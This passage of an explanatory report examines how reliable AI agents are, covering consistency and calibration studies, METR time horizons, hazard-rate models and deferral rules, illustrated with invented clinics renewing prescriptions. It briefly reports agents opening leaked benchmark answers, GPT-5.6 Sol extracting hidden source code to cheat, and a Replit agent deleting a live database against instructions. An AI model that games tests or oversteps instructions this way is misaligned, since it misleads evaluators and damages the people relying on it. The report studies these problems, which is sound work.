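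The testers ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where the developer allowed it. A language model rewrote each instruction in five ways, keeping its meaning but adding the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. In further runs, the testers introduced faults into tool calls, such as timeouts, or changed date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, read the logs and graded any violations.

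Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Part of the reason is the scale, since most models already scored close to 1 on two of the three robustness measures and had little room to improve. Individual measures are more informative. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, part of the researchers' online dashboard, gives these scores on GAIA:

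| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most accurate model in the table and is tied for the best calibration, but its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance. Calibration improved across the study, most clearly in Anthropic's models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's structured tasks and the simulated customer's replies make success easier to recognise.

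Across 15 models, outcome consistency on GAIA ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. The least accurate model, which answered 12.9% of questions correctly, shared the top consistency score because it failed so consistently. Consistency also varied with the kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 puts its overall consistency at 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, so a clinic that tested it on only one would have a poor idea of how it behaves on the other.

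On τ-bench, accuracy rose far more than consistency between two OpenAI models released about four months apart. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 60.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.795, and its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% and 0.829. These figures seem to come from three runs per task instead of five, since 79.5% matches 62 successes out of 78 but no whole number out of 130. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5 on five, so the whole gain in consistency is a difference of one task.

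Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem, which makes them vary more between runs. Agents also tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but take them in a different order. The changing order matters more to an auditor, who has to work out what the agent did, than to a customer.

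Rewording the instructions hurt the models more than tool faults did. Wording scores on GAIA ranged from 0.66 to 1, where 0.66 means the model lost about a third of its successes when the instructions looked like ordinary typing. On tool faults, 14 of the 15 models scored 0.95 or more. Rabanser and colleagues find this contrast counterintuitive, but their fault test was mild. It triggered a fault in one tool call in five, and in their published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and then 70%. The agent would therefore see only about 2% of its calls fail.

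Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the March 2024 model broke rules in 64% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, and severe violations were rare. The clinics' limit counts only serious errors, so it isn't directly comparable with the 6% rate, but an agent that broke a dispensing rule that often would do so about 64 times a day.

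### How much weight the scores can bear

The study's two benchmarks cover a narrow part of what agents do. The researchers tested each with only one agent design, meaning the software that connects the model to its tools, and a different design might change the scores. Their safety results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which can be wrong. They also removed adjustable randomness, which may have made the agents look steadier than they would be in use. The study leaves out deliberate attacks.

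An agent can also look accurate and consistent by copying leaked benchmark answers instead of solving the tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers or look them up on websites that host copies. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results.

The samples are also very small for safety testing. By the rule of three, 78 runs without a violation would show at best that the violation rate was below about 4%. Scores like these can show that an agent is inconsistent, but they can't establish that its violation rate is within a limit of one in 10,000.

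Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. They matched each failure to a measure afterwards and did not test the systems involved, so this is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

The tracker's newest model is from May 2026, and Princeton had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 when it published the final results. *GPT-5.6 got smarter... Then it kept acting*, a later comparison by the data vendor Toloka, reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on repeated runs of matched tasks. However, Toloka ran the two models at different times and cannot rule out hidden changes in the services behind them.

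### Whether greater capability would be enough

An agent that is always right is also consistent, so it would need no separate reliability test. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it of little practical use, since the models they tested are far from perfect. They add that, of two equally accurate agents, one may fail on the same identifiable group of tasks every run and the other on a different group each time, as the steady and erratic renewal agents do.

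An agent with average accuracy *a* must have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, which leaves a lot to measure, but it rises to 0.96 at 99% accuracy and to more than 0.999 at 99.99%. Rabanser and colleagues think accuracy in unsupervised high-stakes work would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there.

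They also reply that researchers will keep designing harder benchmarks, so models will stay well short of perfect scores. That is a good reason for researchers to keep measuring reliability, but it matters less to a clinic, because harder benchmarks don't make its renewals any harder. The point about robustness matters more to clinics. An agent could be right on 99.99% of neatly written test records and still fail when doctors' notes contain abbreviations that the test didn't include.

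Repeated runs are useful to the clinics well before an agent comes near that level. Running 1,000 stored records five times each takes 5,000 decisions, a sixth of the 30,000 that the clinics' limit requires. Someone can spot disagreements without knowing the right answers. If the agent renews a prescription on one run and refuses it on the next for the same record, a pharmacist can review that record first. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the steady version would give patients on blood thinners the same wrong answer all five times.

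## How success falls as tasks get longer

The formula for succeeding on every one of several independent tries also applies to the steps of a single job. If a job has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the whole job, then:

chance of finishing the job = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of 20-step jobs but only 37% of 100-step jobs. Suppose a renewal in the invented clinics takes 20 steps, counting each record the agent opens and each value it compares, and an error in any step could seriously harm the patient. To stay within one serious error in 10,000 renewals, the agent could get only about one step in 200,000 wrong.

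### When the steps don't simply multiply

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that failures are independent, and that the agent never repairs a failed step. The first assumption only simplifies the calculation, since anyone who knows each step's probability of success can multiply those instead. If the other two are wrong, the answer can change a great deal.

Suppose the hypothetical agent's only errors come from one old record format, which 5% of patients have and which it misreads on every line. It still gets 95% of all steps right, but it finishes 95% of its jobs rather than the 36% it would finish if its errors were independent. Dependence between steps can also lower the success rate. A wrong birth date might do no harm by itself but lead the agent to choose a child's dose ten steps later, so an agent that did well on each step in isolation could do badly on the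 whole job.

If the agent notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its failed steps, the chance that a step stays wrong falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). An agent that gets 95% of steps right finishes 60% of 20-step jobs if it repairs half of its failures, and 82% if it repairs 80% of them. But the repair has to come before the mistake has effects that can't be undone, so an agent that misreads a blood result has to reread it before the patient swallows the wrong tablets.

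Separate decisions don't form a chain, because an error in one patient's renewal doesn't affect the next patient's. For the clinics' 1,000 renewals a day, the formula gives only the chance of a day without errors, which is about 90% for an agent exactly at the limit.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in most real jobs, so METR, a research organisation, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it would complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length it would complete 80% of the time. These figures describe how hard a task is, not how long the agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

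METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

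chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *T*₅₀)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

An agent's chance of success can vary from task to task, even among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at around two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was therefore partly like the steady renewal agent and partly like the erratic one.

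### The latest measurements

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents results for public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. It also reports weaker results on tasks that need judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

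Both figures are second-hand, and METR's earlier results show how uncertain a horizon can be. In its January release, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of its limit. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which criticizes applying such figures to real work, puts the later Claude Mythos Preview's horizon for 80% success at four hours.

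The intervals were wide because the suite had few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that no task was longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks also affected the estimates. When METR expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

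Another uncertainty is in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with mostly AI-written code, tested how much errors in those times would matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

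Cheating can also affect a horizon. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. It detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The evidence is therefore stronger for how fast models are improving than for how long a task any one model can complete. A forecaster may care more about the rate of improvement, but someone deciding whether to remove supervision today needs to know what length of task the model can complete at a success rate much higher than 50%.

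### Ord's constant-hazard model

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from the 50% horizon to higher success rates. He borrowed it from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate is the same for every minute of work, measured in human time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

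chance of success = 2^(−*t* / *T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, so an agent that can do a one-day task can't necessarily finish a two-day task by working twice as long. This is the *p*ⁿ model, but it doesn't require deciding what counts as a step, because one 60-minute task carries the same risk as a chain of six 10-minute tasks.

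The horizon for any other success rate *q* follows from the formula:

*T*_q = *T*₅₀ × ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

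Ord checked the constant-hazard model against METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI system at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The constant-hazard model predicts 0.32, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across all the agents, it fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

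People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded about 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes. Or the data may have mixed strong and weak performers. The weak ones fail mostly on shorter tasks, so the strong ones account for most of the successes on long tasks. This flattens the combined curve even if each person's hazard rate never changes.

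### Hamilton's fit and Ord's correction

Ord had called his evidence only suggestive and asked for a formal comparison with other curves. Gus Hamilton later made one using the Weibull distribution, which adds a second number, *k*, to describe how the hazard rate changes:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t* / *T*₅₀)ᵏ)

This is Ord's original model when *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40% of what it was after one hour. At the human value, people with a 50% chance of success at an hour and a half have a 22% chance at 12 hours, which accounts for the result that puzzled Ord.

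In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the correction because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits better.

The correction is good news for very long tasks and bad news for short ones. An agent whose hazard rate falls over time has more of its failures early, so for the same 50% horizon it fails more often on short tasks. The horizon for a success rate *q* becomes:

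*T*_q = *T*₅₀ × (ln(*q*) / ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)

With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/70. For the agent with the 12-hour 50% horizon, the 99% horizon drops from about 10 minutes to about 37 seconds.

A falling hazard rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent gets steadier as it works. Both models estimate the hazard from success on tasks of different lengths, not from when an agent went wrong. If some kinds of task are harder per minute than others, the combined curve will flatten just as it does for a mixture of people, even if the hazard on each kind of task is constant. This explanation is plausible because GPT-5 always completed some tasks and always failed others. The difference matters to the clinics because, as with the steady and erratic agents, they can send risky records to a pharmacist only if they can identify them.

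### Why 99.99% cannot be read off a 50% horizon

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic curve and found that the logistic one fitted slightly better. The logistic curve gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. Ord slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible on general grounds, but he concludes that the data don't show which is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

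The curves differ more at the reliability the clinics need. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a renewal takes a pharmacist two minutes. The table extends each curve to the clinics' limit. For the logistic curve, it uses the steepness that makes the 99% horizon 20 times as long as the Weibull curve's.

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 3.5 hours |
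| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 12 minutes |
| 99.99% horizon | 6 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Failures in 10,000 two-minute tasks | 19 | 201 | 13 |
| 50% horizon needed for one failure in 10,000 two-minute tasks | 231 hours | 84,000 hours | 114 hours |

To fail only once in 10,000 two-minute tasks, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about three working weeks on the logistic curve, or about 42 working years on the Weibull curve. If horizons start at 40 hours and keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach the first figure in about five months and the second in more than three years. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its 99% horizon could be anywhere from 16 seconds to 57 minutes, depending also on whether the Weibull or constant-hazard curve is right.

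All three curves may be wrong for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. So for an agent with a three-minute horizon, reaching 30 minutes is much easier than then reaching five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The shortness of a task is also weaker evidence of safety than the smooth curves suggest, because an agent may fail on two-minute tasks nearly as often as on half-hour ones.

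More testing of the same kind wouldn't establish 99.99% reliability either. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task among 228 were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99.6%. METR's usual test involves about 1,000 runs. If an agent passed all of them, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.3%, which is still 30 times the clinics' limit. Even that bound is too low, because six runs of the same task are not six independent trials. METR expects higher-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the published ones, but their current length can't be worked out from the growth rate.

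The tasks also differ from high-stakes work in ways that probably make the agents look more reliable than they would be there. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes that few tasks are "punishing" and none involves other autonomous agents. An agent that breaks a program in a test can often fix it and still pass, but an agent renewing prescriptions has already failed once it sends out the wrong drug. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for instance, gives a success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours from the company's own research.

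Failures on METR's tasks aren't all serious errors, either. An agent might fail 19 renewals in 10,000 by passing them to a doctor unnecessarily, which wastes some time. Doubling the dose on a single renewal would use up the clinics' allowance for serious errors. Both kinds of failure count the same in a published horizon.

### Cutting long tasks into short ones

Developers can avoid much of the problem with long tasks by dividing the work into short pieces, checking each one, and having the agent repeat any that fail. Under constant hazard, dividing the work doesn't help without the checks, because every piece still has to succeed. The checks let the agent recover from failures, which the *p*ⁿ model leaves out.

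Suppose that an agent gets each of 20 pieces right 95% of the time and that a check catches a fraction *c* of the wrong ones. If every retry is an independent attempt and the check never rejects good work, the chance that an accepted piece is wrong is:

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

A check that catches 90% of errors raises the chance of finishing the whole job correctly from 36% to 90%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 99%. These gains explain how useful but unreliable systems can do work far beyond their 99% horizon. Checking is especially attractive in programming, where it is quick.

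But to finish 99.99% of the 20-piece jobs correctly, the check would have to miss fewer than one error in 10,000. The agent can be much less reliable only because the check is extremely reliable, and someone has to show that it is. Silent errors are the main obstacle. Retries can also do harm. If the agent gets the same piece wrong every time, and a check whose results vary randomly catches the error nine times in ten, the error has a 65% chance of getting through within ten attempts. A safer design would allow one or two retries and then pass the case to a person.

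Some work is also hard to divide. METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that people can't trivially split, so it counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A developer who divides such a task has to pass the right information from each piece to the next, and the combined result can be wrong even if every piece is correct. In the invented clinics, one piece might confirm that a dose is safe for the patient's kidneys and another that it is high enough to control seizures, but the renewal could still be wrong if they used blood tests from different months.

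## Deciding when the facts or the instructions are unclear

METR measures time horizons with tasks that have clear goals and results a program can check. Lee points out that much human work has neither. Workers sometimes can't tell what needs doing, goals change during a project, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about how well it went. In the invented clinics, most prescription renewals are routine, but an agent working alone also receives the records that would make a pharmacist stop and ask someone.

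### Four kinds of ambiguity

A record may lack a fact that the decision depends on, such as a recent kidney test needed to renew a prescription. A good agent looks for the result in the laboratory database, then asks the patient or the doctor, and passes the case on if nobody can supply it in time. An agent that handles this badly fills the gap with last year's result or a typical value, and the renewal then looks just like one based on a recent test.

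Instructions can have several readings. A doctor's note might say "renew for two", which could mean two weeks or two months. If the agent can't ask, it should choose the reading that does the least harm if it turns out to be wrong. For a drug that is dangerous in overdose, it should choose two weeks, because the clinic can issue the rest later. If neither reading is safe, the agent has to ask. The sign of failure is that the agent acted on one reading without recording that another existed.

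Rules can also conflict even when each is clear. One rule might forbid renewals without a blood test in the past six months, while another requires that patients never run out of seizure drugs. If a patient with epilepsy needs a renewal but is overdue for the test, the agent can't obey both. The managers should state in advance which rule takes priority, or allow a week's supply while the patient gets the test. Without that guidance, the agent may break one rule without reporting it, or treat two similar patients differently.

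Cases unlike any the agent has met before, such as the first patient to take a newly approved drug, are the hardest to catch. The sound response is usually to defer, which means passing the case to a person or a safe default. But the agent first has to recognise that the case is new. If it treats the drug like the most similar one it knows, it may report its usual confidence, and an auditor would see nothing odd in the output.

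### When to defer

Deferral has costs too, since it takes up a doctor's time and keeps the patient waiting. The agent should therefore act alone only if:

chance of error × cost of an error < cost of deferring

Suppose the clinics' managers put the cost of a wrong renewal at $5,000, including the harm to the patient, and the cost of a deferral at $50. The expected cost of renewing equals the cost of deferring when the chance of error is 50/5,000, or 1%, so the agent should renew only when the chance of error is below that.

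The threshold varies with the patient. If someone has one day of a seizure drug left and no doctor is available until Monday, deferral might do $2,000 of harm, which raises the threshold to 40%. The clinics would then do better to create a safer option, such as a three-day emergency supply, than to have the agent choose between a likely error and a harmful delay.

The rule also assumes that the doctor gets every deferred case right. If the doctor is wrong with probability *d*, a deferral costs $50 + *d* × $5,000, and the threshold becomes 1% + *d*. If the doctor gets 2% of these cases wrong, the agent should act whenever its own chance of error is below 3%.

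An agent can follow this rule perfectly and still exceed the clinics' limit of one serious error in 10,000 renewals. If every renewal had a 0.9% chance of a serious error, the agent would act on all 1,000 each day and make about nine serious errors. With deferrals at $50, the managers would have to value a serious error at $500,000 for the threshold to match the limit. The $5,000 figure may be a fair average if most wrong renewals do little harm, but the agent needs a separate, much stricter threshold for errors that could put someone in hospital.

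### Why accurate confidence is not enough

The rule works only if the agent is well calibrated, but calibration is not enough. Suppose an agent would get 20 of the day's 1,000 renewals wrong and gives each one a 2% chance of error. Acting on any one renewal has an expected cost of $100, and deferring costs $50, so the agent must defer all of them. The clinics would spend $50,000 a day on deferrals and get no decisions from the agent.

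Suppose a second agent would also get 20 renewals wrong, but its confidence separates easy cases from hard ones. It gives 600 renewals a 0.005% chance of error each, another 300 a 0.29% chance and the last 100 a 19.1% chance, and all three estimates are accurate. The clinics can let it decide the cases it is most confident about and defer the rest, which researchers call selective prediction. Its coverage is the share of cases it decides, and the relevant error rate is the rate among those cases.

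| Renewals the agent decides each day | Renewals it defers | Expected errors per day | Error rate among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 0.03 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 1 in 50 |

Under the $5,000 rule, the agent decides 900 cases, and errors and deferrals together cost about $9,500 a day. But if all the errors are serious, its error rate is ten times the clinics' limit. To meet the limit, it can decide only 600 cases, which leaves staff with more than 13 hours of work a day at two minutes a case.

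An error rate therefore means little without the coverage, because a supplier can make almost any agent look safe by having it decide only the easiest cases. Deferral can also affect some patients more than others. People with several illnesses would probably make up many of the 400, and they would wait longest. The clinics would also have to check that the agent's decisions in the 600 cases are as safe as its confidence suggests. By the rule of three, they would need 30,000 decisions from that group without a serious error, which would take 50 days.

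Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. *AI #196*, by thezvi, informally reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was far too cautious when it identified who wrote a text. When it stated a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. A user with enough past results can correct for that by reading a stated 25% as something much higher. This correction wouldn't help with the agent that gives every case 2%, because its estimates don't distinguish one case from another.

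### Whether models recognise questions they cannot answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests how often language models abstain, or hold back a definite answer, when a question doesn't have one. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 17 existing datasets with three new ones, made by deleting everything but the final question from maths and science problems. Together they contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. A question may be unanswerable because it lacks context, has an unclear intention, rests on a false premise, asks for an opinion, concerns events after the model's training or has no known answer.

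The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Across 20 models, it ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference. Versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) abstained about equally well.

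Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, with declines even in maths and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing context, and they gave definite answers even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Letting them reason for longer made their answers to other questions more accurate but generally made them even worse at abstaining. A carefully written standing instruction increased abstention, though the researchers doubt that it fixes what they consider a basic inability to reason about uncertainty.

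*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes instead that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits the doubts that Kirichenko and colleagues observed in the models' written reasoning. If that internal signal exists, a developer might train the model to use it or build a separate monitor that reads it. Otherwise, the agent needs outside checks, such as a program that rejects any renewal without a recent kidney test.

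The benchmark tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are several generations old, so its scores don't describe current agents. The models also couldn't look anything up, which is the first thing a renewal agent should do. However, the scores can be too high, because the benchmark can count an answer with caveats as abstention, while an agent that renews a prescription with a caveat has still sent out the tablets. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough to show large differences between models but not to measure rare failures.

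### How scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes models' guessing to how they are trained and tested. Early in training, a model learns to produce text like the text it has seen. Where it can't distinguish true statements from false ones, statistical pressure alone leads it to produce some falsehoods. Later training could reduce these, but developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

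Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a one in ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one model answers "I don't know" to the remaining 30 and the other guesses, the first scores 70 and the second scores 73 on average. The model that guesses ranks higher despite giving an average of 27 wrong answers.

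A test can remove this incentive by subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*. At the clinics' threshold of 99% confidence, the penalty is 99 points. That matches their costs, because a wrong decision costs $4,950 more than deferring, which is 99 times the $50 that a right decision saves by avoiding a deferral. With this penalty, the model that guesses would score −2,600 and the model that abstains would still score 70.

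Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests won't be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guessing, so they want to change how existing tests are scored. *AbstentionBench* supports part of their explanation. It examined one model at successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the model abstain less often. This doesn't show that new scoring would produce a model that defers well in a clinic, because a model could learn to abstain on the kinds of question that appear in tests and still guess when a patient's record has an unfamiliar gap.

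### Whether coding agents ask

An agent can often resolve an ambiguity by asking about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-4o shortened each report and removed details such as error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short version with no chance to ask questions, or the short version with a simulated user they could question. The simulated user, also GPT-4o, had the full report, answered only from it, and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

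Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% compared with working from the short version alone. Claude Sonnet 4, the best at using the answers, reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. But the researchers required the agents to ask in this part of the experiment, and the agents did not normally ask unless their instructions told them to.

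Only two of the six models were notably accurate when they had to judge for themselves whether a request was complete. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 3.5 84%. Suppose that 50 of the day's 1,000 renewals in the invented clinics are ambiguous, and that the agent is 89% accurate on both clear and ambiguous cases. It would miss five or six ambiguous renewals a day and raise about 105 unnecessary queries. Only 30% of its queries would concern a real ambiguity, so doctors might start to answer them carelessly.

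An agent that gets an answer may also fail to use it well. Some agents asked which files they needed to change, which they could have found themselves. Qwen 3 Coder solved 55% of problems when it did not receive this information and 52% when it did. The two groups contained different problems, so the answers may not have caused the small drop. But the researchers saw the agent search the code for file locations it had already received, which shows that it was following a fixed routine.

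The experiment probably makes asking look easier than it is. The simulated user replied at once and had the complete report, while a busy doctor may answer the next day or misremember the patient. The shortened reports also left out more technical detail than real vague reports do, which should make their gaps easier to notice. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since worked on the problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026), for example, measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on software tasks and uses the results to train models to ask more useful questions.

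### Asking for help when it would change the decision

Under the deferral rule, an agent asks for help when it is likely to be wrong. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) argue that it should ask when help is likely to improve the decision, and that this depends on the helper as well as the agent. Suppose the renewal agent is equally unsure about two patients. If a doctor can phone the laboratory about one of them but nobody has the missing information about the other, asking for help is worthwhile only for the first patient.

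They define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the result, given the case and the agent's draft decision. A missed-support error occurs when the agent acts alone although help would have improved the result. The goal is to ask as rarely as possible while keeping this conditional probability below a chosen level ε:

P(agent acts alone | help would have improved the result) ≤ ε

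They prove that the best policy is for the agent to ask whenever the value of support reaches a threshold. If doctors would correct the hypothetical agent on 1% of renewals, and ε is also 1%, the agent would miss a needed correction in one renewal out of 10,000. If every such error were serious, these errors alone would use up the clinics' whole allowance, before counting errors the doctors would also have made.

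Nobody knows the value of support in advance, and the agent learns whether help would have mattered only when it asks. The paper's algorithm estimates this value with a score for each case, asks for help when the score is above a threshold, and also asks at random in a small share of the other cases. If that share is 5%, each missed-support error found this way represents about 20 such errors. After finding one, the algorithm lowers the threshold so that the agent asks more often. This method doesn't depend on future cases resembling past ones, so it avoids one weakness of ordinary testing.

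Kiyani and colleagues tested the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, on medical diagnosis, database queries, household planning and maths. In all four, the method asked for help far less often than the model did when deciding for itself, with a similar or lower rate of missed-support errors. This suggests that a separate program may be better than the model at deciding when to ask for help.

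The method would learn slowly at the error rates the clinics want. If the agent decides 600 renewals a day alone and the algorithm sends a random 5% of them to a doctor, the doctor sees 30. If one in 20,000 such decisions contains an error, the clinics would find one about every 22 months on average. The guarantee covers only the overall share of missed-support errors, so an agent could satisfy it while missing most of the errors that affect a small group of patients.

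### Judgement when there is no agreed answer

Some decisions remain unclear even when the agent has all the facts, because experts weigh those facts differently. Developers have fewer ways to train models to make these decisions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, has made models better at coding and maths because a program can check the answers, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear.

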